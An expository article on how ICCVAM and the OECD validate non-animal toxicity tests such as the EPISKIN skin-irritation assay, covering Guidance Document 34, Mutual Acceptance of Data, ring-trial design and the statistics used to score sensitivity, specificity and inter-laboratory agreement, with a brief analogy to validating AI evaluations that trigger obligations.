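# Formal validation of regulatory toxicity tests by ICCVAM and the OECD, and what it implies for AI tests that trigger obligations

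## Why regulators ask for validated toxicity tests, and who validates them

In regulatory toxicology, validation means establishing that a test method is reliable and relevant for a stated purpose. A test method is a defined laboratory or computer procedure that provides information about a chemical's hazard and includes a rule for interpreting the results. Government agencies use these tests to help decide how people may label, sell, store and dispose of pesticides, cosmetics and industrial chemicals. In the United States, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM), a committee of federal agencies, coordinates the review of new tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, coordinates this work internationally.

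Suppose a company wants to sell a new solvent and must show a regulatory agency whether it irritates skin. The traditional evidence comes from the Draize test, in which a technician puts the chemical on a patch of a rabbit's shaved skin and scores the redness and swelling over the following days. Toxicologists began developing replacements for animal tests in the 1960s, and the Draize skin and eye tests were among their first targets (Kojima, 2025, *History of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) test guidelines*). One replacement uses a small sheet of human skin cells grown in the laboratory. The technician puts the chemical on the sheet, rinses it off, and later measures how much of the tissue is still alive. The company would like to submit that result instead of rabbit data, and the agency has to decide whether to trust it.

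Many countries classify chemicals under a United Nations scheme, the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling (GHS), which may class a chemical as corrosive to skin, as an irritant, or as neither. The category determines the warning on the label. ICCVAM's *Biennial Progress Report 2022-2023* (2024) explains that hazard information also informs decisions about use, storage and disposal. For some products, it also informs whether an authority restricts or approves them.

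The test can make two kinds of error. A false negative passes an irritant as harmless, so the solvent goes on sale without a warning and users discover the problem when they get a rash. A false positive flags a harmless chemical. Nobody gets hurt directly, but the company pays for an unnecessary warning, drops the product, or commissions more studies, and users learn to take warnings less seriously. Regulators generally worry more about false negatives. Kojima writes that safety assessment calls for protocols that produce as few false negatives as possible, even if that makes them more sensitive than the animal test.

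That preference leads to more false warnings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 new chemicals, 100 of which irritate skin. A test that misses 5% of the irritants and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless chemicals would let 5 irritants through and put warnings on 180 harmless chemicals. Nearly two in three of its 275 warnings would be wrong. Moving the cut-off to catch the last 5 irritants would usually add more false warnings. An agency might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it needs to know both error rates first, and it can't learn either from the result for one solvent. To measure them, someone has to run the test on a set of chemicals whose effects are already known.

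### What validation means

Validation consists mostly of running that exercise and checking that other laboratories get the same answers. The OECD published the standard definition in 2005, and the National Academies quote it in *Using 21st Century Science to Improve Risk-Related Evaluations* (2017). Under that definition, validation establishes a test's reliability and relevance for a stated purpose. Reliability is how closely results agree within and between laboratories over time when everyone follows the same protocol (written step-by-step instructions). Relevance is how accurately the test measures or predicts the effect of interest and how useful it is for its stated purpose.

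A test can be reliable without being relevant. Measuring a chemical's acidity would give much the same reading in every competent laboratory, but it would miss every pH-neutral irritant, including many detergents. A skin-cell test, on the other hand, might have the right biology but be too unreliable for a regulator to use because the result depends on how hard the technician rinses the cells.

Organisers usually run a ring trial to check whether results agree between laboratories. Several laboratories follow the same protocol on the same chemicals, which are normally coded so that the people testing them don't know which is which.

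A test is validated only for a stated purpose, so a claim that it is validated should say what that purpose is. For example, OECD guideline 492, which covers eye tests on laboratory-grown tissue, is for identifying chemicals that need no classification for eye irritation or serious eye damage. A chemical that passes needs no label for these hazards. One that doesn't pass might be a mild irritant, a severe one, or a false positive, and the test is not meant to distinguish between these. Kojima notes that no single non-animal guideline for eye irritation or skin sensitisation (allergy) can settle a GHS classification by itself, which is why the OECD later issued guidelines for combining them.

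The *ICCVAM Authorization Act of 2000* requires every U.S. federal agency whose programmes require or recommend toxicity testing to ensure that a new or revised test is valid for its proposed use before requiring, recommending or encouraging it. The rule applies to new animal tests as well as to alternatives. As worded, it covers only new and revised methods, so an agency that was already asking for data from rabbit tests in 2000 did not have to validate those tests retroactively.

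### Mutual Acceptance of Data

Trade makes this harder because companies sell the same chemical in many countries. If every authority required its own study, a company would pay for the same skin test repeatedly, and laboratories would use more animals without learning anything new. Trust was also a problem. In the 1970s, some governments discovered that testing laboratories had submitted fraudulent studies, according to the questions and answers on the system that followed (OECD, 2015).

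That system is Mutual Acceptance of Data. Under the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), safety data from one member country "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment" if the laboratory followed an OECD Test Guideline and good laboratory practice. A Test Guideline is an internationally agreed description of a test method, and good laboratory practice is a quality system for how a laboratory plans, performs, records and archives its studies. Decisions of this kind are legally binding on every member country that does not abstain when the OECD Council adopts them. The OECD lists seven non-members that have since taken on the same obligation in full: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

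"Accepted" here means only that a country that receives a qualifying study cannot ask the company to repeat it. The country still interprets the results and makes its own decision about the product. It can ask for further tests if it needs more information. If it doesn't need data on that hazard, it can decide how to use the study, or whether to use it.

Even in this narrow form, the obligation is serious, and it explains why a shared system needs tests that work the same way in every laboratory. A country that gives up the power to order a repeat test needs another reason to trust the results. Good laboratory practice provides part of that reason. National inspectors visit laboratories and audit studies, and officials from other countries normally evaluate each national inspection programme every ten years. But the national inspectors check the laboratory's process, not the science behind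 the method, so a laboratory could follow good practice fully while running a worthless test.

Suppose a lab in Osaka used the skin-cell test and found the solvent to be an irritant, while a lab in Lyon found it harmless. The company could have the study done in Lyon, and no other country in the system could ask it to run the study again. The only protection is to establish, before the test becomes a guideline, that the two labs will get the same result and that it will usually be right. The National Academies credit the 1981 Decision with prompting a formal international validation process. The OECD's page on validation adds that data from validated methods are less open to rebuttal and dispute and give greater legal certainty.

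The savings from Mutual Acceptance of Data are less certain than the usual figure suggests. The background note to the Decision says the system saves governments and industry more than EUR 309 million a year. That figure comes from the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), but the summary there gives it as the total saving from the OECD's work on chemicals, with Mutual Acceptance of Data as a major basis for it. A 2010 estimate was around EUR 150 million. The OECD also calculates that the system spares almost 33,000 animals a year in the testing of new industrial chemicals alone. These are the OECD's estimates of the benefits of its own work, so they are best treated as rough. It is hard to doubt that the system saves money, since paying for one study costs less than paying for several.

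### Who does the validating

Companies, universities and government laboratories invent the tests. A small set of public bodies organises or reviews the evidence for them.

According to ICCVAM, Congress directed the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, a US government research institute, to develop and validate new tests and to establish criteria for accepting them. The institute's director later set up ICCVAM as an ad hoc committee in 1997. The Authorization Act of 2000 made the committee permanent, named 15 member agencies and allowed any other agency that uses animal tests or regulates on the basis of them to join. The National Institute of Standards and Technology joined in 2017, the research office of the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2020 and the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences in 2024 (ICCVAM, 2025). ICCVAM's *Member Roster* (2026) lists 18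 agencies as of that June. They include regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, as well as research bodies and the Department of Defense.

ICCVAM evaluates and recommends tests but cannot make anyone use them. Under the Act, agencies must adopt a recommendation unless they find the test inadequate for their needs, but they have final authority over how they incorporate the recommendation. The National Academies observed in 2017 that agencies had not always implemented the methods ICCVAM recommended, and that this was causing growing concern.

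A support centre, the National Toxicology Program Interagency Center for the Evaluation of Alternative Toxicological Methods (NICEATM), does much of the technical work. Its staff analyse data, support the expert panels that review tests, and coordinate independent validation studies.

Europe started earlier, with the European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods (ECVAM) in 1991. In 2011, the EU Reference Laboratory for Alternatives to Animal Testing (EURL ECVAM), which is part of the European Commission's in-house research service, took over its tasks. EURL ECVAM coordinates the independent evaluation, for the EU, of whether tests are reliable and relevant for specific purposes.

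Japan created its validation centre, JaCVAM, partly because the health ministry had not accepted the result of the country's largest validation study. Government scientists and the cosmetics industry had carried out that study, on alternatives to the rabbit eye test. They planned it meticulously and included animal experiments for comparison, but it covered only cosmetic raw materials, and no independent reviewers examined it afterwards. JaCVAM opened in November 2005 inside the National Institute of Health Sciences to assess tests for regulatory use and join validation studies where necessary. In 2009 it agreed to cooperate with ICCVAM, ECVAM and Health Canada so that the centres would stop duplicating one another's studies.

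The key group at the OECD is the working party of national coordinators, the officials who represent their countries in the Test Guidelines Programme. The US coordinator is also on ICCVAM's roster. A proposal for a new guideline usually begins in one country and goes through the coordinators before reaching the OECD's higher committees and its Council. There are now more than 160 Test Guidelines. By Kojima's count, 76 of them concerned human health in November 2024, and 31 of those described methods that need no live animals.

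### Validated, standardised, accepted

*Critical appraisal of the European Commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* (Čavoški, Holden and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three things that people in the field often conflate: a method that has passed validation, a method that has become an OECD guideline, and data that a regulator accepts in a given case.

Validation yields a scientific finding about a method for a particular purpose. A European or national body can reach that finding without waiting for other countries, and a company can submit data from the method before an OECD guideline exists.

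A guideline is an agreement between governments, and it brings Mutual Acceptance of Data. A validation study does not guarantee a guideline. The Bhas 42 assay, a cell test for cancer-causing chemicals, went through an international validation study with JaCVAM's participation, but the results were not strong enough to support one. The OECD instead published a guidance document on the assay, which does not place the same obligation on other countries to accept the data. One guideline can also cover several methods. Guideline 439, for skin irritation on laboratory-grown human skin, covers seven commercial skin models, which were added between 2010 and 2021. A guideline does not create a duty to test, and each national authority decides what data it wants.

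The acceptance that matters most to the company with the solvent is a regulator's decision about one substance. Čavoški and colleagues point out that neither a validated method nor a guideline guarantees it, because the regulator still has to judge whether the data answer the question at hand. This is consistent with the 1981 Decision, which uses "acceptance" in a different sense. Under Mutual Acceptance of Data, a country accepts the *study*, meaning that it will not demand a repeat. A regulator who accepts the *data* in a particular case relies on them to reach a conclusion. The second kind of acceptance can also happen without the first. OECD (2015) confirms that governments may use a study that followed no guideline, including one based on a method too new to have one, if they believe the study is scientifically valid.

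Čavoški and colleagues worry that Europe, by measuring its progress in OECD guidelines, makes the replacement of animal tests depend on a slow process of international consensus when validation within the EU might be enough. They still accept that an international standard is worth having, and suggest using the European route in the meantime. The OECD defends the slower process on the grounds that a result every country must accept saves repeat testing and is harder to challenge. Both sides could be right, depending on how many markets the company wants to sell its solvent in.

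A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence. An AI trigger test is a test whose result on an AI model sets off a legal duty or a commitment in a developer's safety framework. Errors in either direction are therefore harmful, and people who did not run the test may have to act on its result. Toxicologists have worked since the early 1990s on how to show that a test can be relied on in this way, and their record gives some evidence of what it would take to show this for AI tests.

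## What Guidance Document 34 requires a test to show

The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005), known as Guidance Document 34, is the main international text on how to show that a test is reliable and relevant. It sets out eight principles for validating a test and a separate list of criteria for regulators deciding whether to accept one.

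By 1994 several European and American centres had published their own proposals for how validation should work. That October the national coordinators of the Test Guidelines Programme decided to reconcile these proposals instead of developing another, according to the OECD's abstract of the report that followed. A workshop at Solna, in Sweden, agreed on the eight principles in 1996. The principles were widely accepted, but people wanted more detail, so the OECD began drafting a fuller document in 1998. A conference in Stockholm in March 2002 agreed on 40 recommendations for improving the draft. Many participants thought the draft dealt badly with how to turn a test's raw readings into a conclusion about a chemical, and with how to use data from people.

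In its *Comments on the Revised (October 2003) Draft Guidance Document No. 34* (2004), ICCVAM objected that the OECD seemed to be making itself a validation authority in the next draft. Member countries already had to accept data from tests that followed OECD guidelines, so one organisation would be running the validation studies, judging them and in effect accepting the result. Some of ICCVAM's member agencies opposed the draft unless the OECD disclaimed any intention of becoming a validation authority. The published version allows the OECD to run validation studies, along with governments, companies and specialised centres such as ICCVAM.

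A workshop in Berlin in July 2004 ended without agreement on which kinds of test need a formal rule for interpreting their results. A meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, dealt with the remaining comments that October, and the OECD published the document in August 2005, seven years after work on it began.

### Defining the test

Two commercial models of human skin, EPISKIN and EpiDerm, are real counterparts to the solvent company's skin-cell test. They went through a European validation study between 2003 and 2006, which the organisers ran according to the draft guidance. EPISKIN's progress shows what each principle means in practice.

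Under the first principle, whoever proposes a test must state the scientific need for it and the regulatory purpose it will serve. A written statement is enough, and it stops regulators from using the test for a decision that nobody checked it for. EPISKIN's purpose was to replace the Draize rabbit test in deciding whether a chemical needed the EU's skin-irritation label. The study's organisers also picked chemicals that covered the three GHS categories (irritant, mild irritant and non-irritant) so that they could compare the results with that scheme later. ECVAM (2006) concluded in its summary report that neither skin model in the study predicted the GHS categories well enough. The same readings could therefore support one use of EPISKIN and not another.

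The second principle concerns the endpoint, meaning what the test measures. A test's developers have to explain how the endpoint relates to the harm that regulators care about, and where that relationship does not hold. This is awkward for EPISKIN because the rabbit test scores redness and swelling, which both depend on blood vessels, and laboratory-grown skin has none. The developers instead measured cell survival using MTT, a dye that living cells convert to another colour. Cell survival had been the most promising of several possible endpoints compared in earlier work.

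A relationship of this kind can be mechanistic, meaning that scientists understand why the endpoint tracks the harm, or just a correlation. The OECD accepts both and prefers tests with biological relevance. ICCVAM had wanted a stronger statement, that understanding the biology is the most important aspect of any test. It cited the twenty-year, multi-million-dollar effort to predict cancer in rodents from quick tests for genetic damage. Each of those tests measured a single biological effect, while cancer results from several, so ICCVAM thought they were bound to fall short. A correlation can be strong among the chemicals used to find it but fail for chemicals that cause harm in a different way.

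The third principle requires a detailed protocol that anyone can obtain. Without one, two laboratories could run different tests under the same name. In the EPISKIN test, a technician applies the chemical to the tissue for 15 minutes, rinses it off, leaves the tissue for 42 hours and then measures how much of it is alive. L'Oréal, which led the work on EPISKIN, lengthened this wait in 2003 to give serious damage time to develop and slight damage time to heal. Each run uses three pieces of tissue per chemical, along with untreated tissue and tissue exposed to a known irritant, and the laboratory has to repeat the run if results from the three pieces vary too much.

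The protocol must also include the criteria for interpreting results. When a test doesn't measure the harm directly, developers usually supply a prediction model, a rule fixed in advance that turns the raw readings into a classification. EPISKIN's rule classified a chemical as an irritant if tissue survival was 50% or less of that in untreated tissue. Under the OECD's definition, a complete prediction model also states the test's purpose, all the results it could give and how accurate the predictions are. Animal tests that measure the harm directly need clear criteria for a positive, negative or unclear result, but usually don't need a prediction model.

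The study showed why the rule should be fixed in advance. The survival test was missing too many irritants, so the organisers also measured the release of interleukin-1α, a protein that signals inflammation, for chemicals that had passed. L'Oréal set a cut-off beforehand, at five times the release from untreated tissue. This gave different answers in different laboratories, so ECVAM replaced it with a fixed concentration, which it chose after seeing the data. With the new cut-off, EPISKIN's detection rate for irritants rose from 74.7% to 90.7%, with a few more false positives. But a cut-off chosen to suit the 58 chemicals in the study will usually perform less well on other chemicals.

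The OECD allows such changes if the organisers document them and describe the effects. The study's managers recommended the combined test as the replacement for the rabbit test and reported that only the combination met the criteria for full replacement. But in the *Statement on the Validity of In-Vitro Tests for Skin Irritation* (2007), ECVAM's scientific advisory committee endorsed cell survival alone as the basis for replacement and called the protein measurement a useful adjunct. This decision kept to the rule that had been set in advance, but the endorsed test missed about one irritant in four.

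Developers also have to describe the test's applicability domain, meaning the kinds of chemical and the range of responses for which it works reliably. Some chemicals change the colour of MTT by themselves, which can make dead tissue look alive, so EPISKIN's protocol includes a correction for them. Others react with the plastic that holds the tissue, which nobody had thought of before the study. This is apparently why EpiDerm, which used a different plastic from EPISKIN, classified the irritant bromohexane as harmless. An applicability domain written at the start of a study is therefore partly a guess, and the developers may have to revise it when the results come in.

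The last part of the definition is the test's place in a testing strategy. The test may be used to answer a question by itself, to provide one result among several, or to select which chemicals go on to a slower test.

### Checking that it works

The fourth principle, reliability, requires organisers to provide data on how much a test's results vary within a laboratory, between laboratories and over time, because some tests work only when their developers run them. Five candidate tests for skin irritation entered prevalidation, the small studies that check whether a protocol is ready for a full ring trial. Two dropped out because their results were not reproducible enough.

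L'Oréal, Unilever and Sanofi-Synthélabo each used EPISKIN to test the 58 chemicals in three separate runs. According to ECVAM's 2007 statement, repeated runs within a laboratory gave the same classification 93.9% of the time, and the three laboratories agreed on 89.5% of classifications. The 2006 summary report put the agreement between laboratories at 86.2%. For EpiDerm, the 2007 statement put it at 88.5% and the 2006 report at 74.1%. The 2007 figures for agreement between laboratories compare each laboratory's median classification, which hides a run that differs from the other two, and this may explain part of the difference. The fourth principle sets no pass mark. The OECD tells the organisers to decide before the study starts how much agreement is enough.

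The fifth principle requires organisers to try the test on reference chemicals, whose hazards are already known. These should represent the substances the test will be used on, and should preferably be coded so that technicians don't know which is which. A technician who knows that a sample is an irritant may read a borderline result as positive. Coding doesn't stop developers from tuning the test to the known results beforehand.

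EPISKIN's developers refined its protocol using the same 20 chemicals whose effects it had failed to predict during prevalidation. Good results on those 20 would then have proved little, so the task force overseeing the work insisted on a preliminary round with new chemicals before the full study. In that round, EPISKIN correctly identified 67% of the irritants and 91% of the non-irritants. The managers let it proceed because almost all the chemicals it misclassified were close to the boundary between irritant and non-irritant.

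The sixth principle calls for a comparison with existing toxicity data and with information from the species that regulators want to protect. The comparison is meant to identify tests that are consistent and well documented but wrong about people. For skin irritation, the species is human, and the OECD agrees that human data are the most relevant, but they are hard to get. Doctors record accidents and poisonings but rarely record harmless exposures, so human records often can't show how many false positives a test gives. When human data are lacking, animal data become the default reference.

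The organisers of the EPISKIN study judged it against results in rabbits, so a result that was correct for people could count as an error. *ChemSkin Reference Chemical Database for the Development of an In Vitro Skin Irritation Test* reports that di-n-propyl disulphide irritates rabbits but not people. EPISKIN's survival test classed the chemical as harmless, and the study counted that as an error. When the organisers added the protein measurement, EPISKIN classed it as an irritant, and the study counted that as a success.

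Readers can find this case because ECVAM's report lists the result for every chemical, and the seventh principle exists to allow that sort of checking. Reviewers must be able to see the full data set from the validation study, including unfavorable results. From summary percentages alone, they couldn't tell whether the errors were scattered or concentrated in one kind of chemical, or whether someone had left out a bad run.

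The eighth principle is that laboratories should normally produce the data under good laboratory practice. The OECD softened "normally" to "ideally" in a reworded table of the principles, partly because the laboratories that invent tests are often not set up for it. Laboratories that depart from it must say so and describe how that might affect the results. The principle guards against careless or invented records. For EPISKIN, the quality of the tissue also mattered, since a bad batch would spoil a well-run test. Independent auditors inspected the factories that made both models, in Lyon and in Ashland, Massachusetts, before the testing began.

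### Screening tests and definitive tests

The same study evaluated EpiDerm with nearly the same protocol but supported a different use for it. EpiDerm identified only 57.3% of the irritants. ECVAM's committee concluded that a positive result from EpiDerm was reliable, but that a chemical with a negative result might need further testing.

The OECD defines a screening test as a quick, simple test used to sort chemicals or set priorities. A definitive test gives enough information to characterise a hazard without always requiring another test. If regulators used EpiDerm as a definitive test on 100 irritants, about 43 would go on sale without a warning. If they used it for screening and sent every negative on to a second test, the second test might catch those 43. The same error rate would then lead to extra testing and delay, but not necessarily to irritants being sold without a warning.

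A screening test therefore needs the strongest evidence about the results that nobody will check again. For EpiDerm, those are the positives, and the committee's word "reliably" seems too strong for them. EpiDerm wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless chemicals. If one in ten new chemicals is an irritant, it would correctly flag 57 out of every 1,000 chemicals and wrongly flag about 146. The eye test in guideline 492 clears chemicals instead of flagging them, so its false negatives matter more.

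A definitive test needs good evidence about both false positives and false negatives, for every kind of chemical it will be used on. If the test is also meant to replace an existing one, the OECD wants the validation study to show unambiguously that the new test performs at least as well.

The evidence needed also depends on how closely the test resembles what it predicts. The OECD gives the example of a test on duckweed, a small floating plant, for chemicals that harm water plants. Its ring trial involved 37 laboratories in 15 countries but only two chemicals. The test measures harm to a water plant directly, so the main open question was whether laboratories would get the same result. Two chemicals would be far too few for EPISKIN, which has to be shown to predict a rash from cell survival in a dish. The organisers of the duckweed trial also didn't hold a formal peer review.

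### What regulators ask for beyond validation

A test can go through this whole process and still fail. The OECD calls a test "validated" once the studies are complete, but "valid" only if it performed well enough for its purpose.

Regulators then have their own criteria. They want independent experts with nothing to gain from the outcome to have reviewed the evidence in the open. They also want data at least as useful for assessing risk as those from existing tests, so that people and the environment get comparable or better protection. The reference chemicals should also resemble the products the agency deals with. A pesticide agency, for example, would have learned little from Japan's eye-irritation study of cosmetic ingredients.

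Other criteria are practical. The test should tolerate small departures from the protocol, and trained staff in any properly equipped laboratory should be able to run it. EPISKIN met the second of these criteria fairly easily. L'Oréal's staff taught the method to laboratories that had never used it, and the trainees classified the practice chemicals consistently. A test should also be quick and cheap enough that companies are likely to use it. Its sponsor should justify the need for a new test on scientific, ethical or economic grounds, which include sparing animals.

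The Solna workshop said only that, where a test needs highly specialised equipment or materials, someone should try to make it easier for other laboratories to run. The OECD's secretariat added a note that, under current policy, a test should not depend on equipment or material from a single source, which would rule out patented methods. The workshop had not discussed patents and had referred the question to a higher level. The OECD's reasons for the policy are that every potential user should be able to obtain the method and that a guideline should not give one company a monopoly.

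This was a problem for laboratory-grown skin, which companies manufacture and sell under brand names. The OECD addresses it by describing the method in general terms and publishing the performance that any similar product has to match. *Test No. 439*, the skin-irritation guideline, takes this approach, so a company with a rival skin model can try to qualify under the same guideline.

These requirements bind regulators only loosely. In 2005 the OECD did not require a test to go through validation or peer review before it became a guideline. It also recognised that an authority could accept results from an unvalidated test, for instance to help explain a finding from another study. But it discouraged authorities from accepting tests that had not gone through validation, and asked for a written justification where an authority thought validation unnecessary.

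### The exemption for older animal tests

Guidance Document 34 acknowledges that regulators and companies had accepted many toxicity tests after years of routine use, without formal validation by present-day criteria, and that OECD Test Guidelines were "largely based upon such test methods". Some of these older tests are now the standard for judging new ones. The ICCVAM Authorization Act makes a similar exception in the United States.

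Exempting older tests from validation looks like a double standard. Before EPISKIN could replace a rabbit test, it had to be tried on coded chemicals in three laboratories and assessed by a review panel and an advisory committee. An older animal test could stay in use without any of this. This protects the older test even if it is the worse of the two. It also distorts the comparison, because when the two disagree, the new test is assumed to be the one in error.

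The OECD's reply is that the older tests have a history of use and have proved their worth. Regulators have seen decades of results from them and have had time to learn where they go wrong. The OECD also generally places more confidence in a test the closer its measurements are to the effect of concern. Animal tests can have an advantage here, since researchers can see a rabbit's skin redden and swell. Suspending every unvalidated test would also have left some agencies unable to do much of their work. ICCVAM thought it unlikely that most of the tests these agencies used to meet their legal duties could be validated under the scheme in the draft, particularly for products such as vaccines, which may need a test designed for a single product.

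The practical argument is a good reason for keeping older tests in use. Their history of use is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because everyday experience reveals false negatives much better than false positives. If a test misses an irritant, people get rashes and may complain. If it flags a harmless chemical, people wear gloves, nothing happens, and the warning seems to have worked, so a test could give false positives for decades without anyone noticing.

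Guidance Document 34 warns that wide use of a test in research or product development may not have produced the systematic data needed to judge its reliability and relevance. If someone proposes such a test for regulatory use, its sponsor has to find or generate those data. The same objection applies to an animal test that regulators have used for fifty years, unless somebody has measured how often it is wrong.

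## How a multi-laboratory validation study is run and scored

Organisers usually run a prospective study, planned before anyone produces the data, to find out how often a test is wrong and whether laboratories agree on its results. Guidance Document 34 sets out the stages. Much of the work comes before the ring trial, when a bad protocol is still fairly easy to fix.

### Getting a test ready

Developers begin with a protocol that works in their own laboratory. They try different settings for each step, such as how long a chemical stays on the tissue, and keep the ones that give the most consistent results. By the end they should have a first version of the prediction model and instructions that other laboratories can follow. The OECD warns that a test can do well in its developer's laboratory, or on a narrow range of chemicals, and then do worse in a validation study. Staff who have run a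 test for years may do things that the written instructions leave out.

In prevalidation, at least one outside laboratory follows the test instructions with a small set of chemicals. Its staff discover which steps are ambiguous, and the organisers learn what readings to expect from the control substances in a good run. The organisers also get a first estimate of how reliable and accurate the test is. They can then start a full ring trial, send the test back for more work or abandon it. The OECD also lets them skip the formal ring trial and go straight to independent review if the prevalidation results, older data and knowledge of the biology are together strong enough.

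Prevalidation mainly saves organisers from paying several laboratories to study a test that isn't ready. *ECVAM's activities in validating alternative tests for skin corrosion and irritation* reports that none of the five candidate tests for skin irritation met the criteria for a full study at first, so EPISKIN and EpiDerm went back for refinement.

Running a test in several laboratories can also uncover unexpected problems. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* (Jacobs, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on embryonic stem cells that needed the cells to float freely in a dish. The laboratories ordered dishes with the right product number from the right supplier, but the cells stuck to the plastic, probably because the manufacturer sterilised the dishes differently for the American market.

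The sponsor, which may be a government, a validation centre or a company, appoints a management team to approve the design, the laboratories and the chemicals. The team's members should have no personal or financial stake in the result. This is harder to arrange than it used to be. The European Commission paid in full for the early European studies, but Jacobs and colleagues report that private sponsors increasingly fund validation studies, and that avoiding conflicts of interest is a main challenge.

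A statistician should join the team from the start, because it is too late to add missing chemicals once testing is over. The statistician should also know enough biology to recognise an odd result. Before testing begins, the statistician works out how many chemicals and repeat runs the study needs, how to analyse the data and what would count as a pass. The team puts these decisions into a project plan that every laboratory agrees to follow.

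The laboratories need competent staff, suitable facilities and good records. A lead laboratory among them trains the others. The OECD cautions that an inexperienced laboratory may affect the results, but an experienced one can too. In one study of tests for cell poisoning, a laboratory that had worked with similar tests got different results from both the lead laboratory and a newcomer. Its staff had been treating the culture plates to help the cells grow, which made the cells less sensitive to the control poison. The organisers discovered this at a face-to-face training session.

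### From coded samples to final data

A separate group usually picks the chemicals, preferably with help from the regulators who will use the test. The group needs chemicals that have good existing data, range from strongly hazardous to harmless, and resemble the mix the test will be used on in practice. The OECD advises including few chemicals that a simpler check would catch, such as strong acids, because these make a test look better than it is. Borderline chemicals have the opposite effect, and Jacobs and colleagues note that a test's chances of passing have depended partly on how many chemicals in the set were close to its cut-off.

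A central store should buy a single batch of each chemical, give every sample its own code and ship the samples in packaging that hides what they are. Because technicians may unknowingly handle something dangerous, the laboratory also receives basic facts, such as storage instructions, and sealed envelopes describing the hazards. Staff may open these only in an emergency. At the end of the study, they return all the envelopes and explain in writing why any were opened.

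Living tissue is harder to ship than chemicals. In a transatlantic study of another laboratory-grown skin, several deliveries of the tissue arrived at least a day late. The laboratories had no instructions for late deliveries, so they tested the tissue anyway. Jacobs and colleagues report that the late deliveries were associated with more invalid runs and more results that did not match the rest.

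The protocol cannot change once the blinded runs begin. Each laboratory tests every chemical a set number of times and repeats a run only if that run fails the protocol's quality checks. When the set of chemicals is large, the OECD suggests starting with part of it, checking each laboratory's records, and dropping any laboratory that can't follow the instructions.

The laboratories send their full data to the managers, who look for departures from the protocol and decide whether to repeat a test or exclude a result. The managers have to document the reason for any exclusion, and the OECD's general rule is that the analysis includes all data from all laboratories. The managers should make these decisions before anyone breaks the code. Otherwise they could improve the agreement between laboratories by finding fault with whichever one disagreed.

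The OECD prefers independent statisticians to apply the prediction model to the readings and compare the resulting classifications with one another and with the known hazards. Changing the model at this stage can make the test look more accurate than it is. *Validation of the Epi2SensA Method Using the EpiDerm™ Model for Skin Sensitization* reports a trial of a skin-allergy test in which four laboratories, one of them owned by the tissue's manufacturer, tested 20 coded chemicals. The test performed substantially better under a modified prediction model, with an accuracy of 88.3%, than under the original. If the organisers chose the modification after seeing the results, that figure is probably too high, as with EPISKIN's revised protein cut-off.

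### The formulas

Two of the standard scores measure agreement. Within-laboratory reproducibility is the share of chemicals that get the same classification every time one laboratory tests them:

$$\text{Within-laboratory reproducibility} = \frac{\text{chemicals with the same classification in every run}}{\text{chemicals tested in that laboratory}}$$

Between-laboratory concordance compares the laboratories' final classifications:

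$$\text{Between-laboratory concordance} = \frac{\text{chemicals that every laboratory classified the same way}}{\text{chemicals tested in every laboratory}}$$

The other scores compare the test with the known hazards. Let TP (true positives) be the hazardous chemicals that the test detects and FN (false negatives) the ones it misses. TN (true negatives) are the harmless chemicals it clears, and FP (false positives) the ones it flags. Then:

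$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{Specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

In an invented example, three laboratories each test the same 40 coded chemicals three times. Twenty of the chemicals are hazardous. Each laboratory classifies a chemical by the majority result of its three runs, and the overall classification is the majority result across the three laboratories.

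In the first laboratory, 37 of the 40 chemicals get the same classification in all three runs, so its within-laboratory reproducibility is 92.5%. The figures for the other two laboratories are 36 (90%) and 34 (85%). All three laboratories agree on 35 chemicals, so the between-laboratory concordance is 87.5%. Jacobs and colleagues mention targets of 85% within laboratories and 80% between them for such trials, so this test would just pass.

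Concordance depends on the counting method. When one laboratory out of three disagrees, the other two still agree with each other, so counting agreement by pairs of laboratories would give 91.7% from the same data. Under the formula above, adding a fourth laboratory could lower the concordance but never raise it, so figures from trials with different numbers of laboratories are hard to compare.

The overall classifications come out like this:

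| | Classified as hazardous | Classified as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous chemicals | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless chemicals | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Sensitivity is 18/20 (90%), specificity is 16/20 (80%), and accuracy is 34/40 (85%). Accuracy is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of chemicals. If only one chemical in ten were hazardous, the same test would be 81% accurate, while a test that called everything harmless would be 90% accurate.

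### How many chemicals a study needs

A sensitivity of 90% sounds precise, but it comes from only 20 chemicals. With a different 20, the test might have missed one or five. Statisticians express this doubt as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies. The Wilson interval suits small samples:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

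In this formula, p̂ is the observed rate (0.9), n is the number of hazardous chemicals (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the test might miss as few as one hazardous chemical in 33 or as many as nearly one in three. A regulator would view the test very differently at those two miss rates.

Even if the test had detected all 20, the interval would start at 84%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many chemicals. For example, detecting 72 out of 80 gives an interval of 81% to 95%. Measuring specificity with the same precision would take another 80 or so harmless chemicals, for a total of about 160. Agreement scores based on so few chemicals are also imprecise. In the skin-allergy trial, the laboratories' concordance was 85%, or 17 of 20 chemicals, which gives an interval of 64% to 95%.

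Counting every laboratory's results separately does not solve this problem, because results for the same chemical are not independent. If a chemical irritates skin by a route that the tissue lacks, every laboratory will miss it, however many take part. Three laboratories testing 20 hazardous chemicals produce 60 classifications. If 54 are correct, treating all 60 as independent gives an interval of 80% to 95%, which is too narrow.

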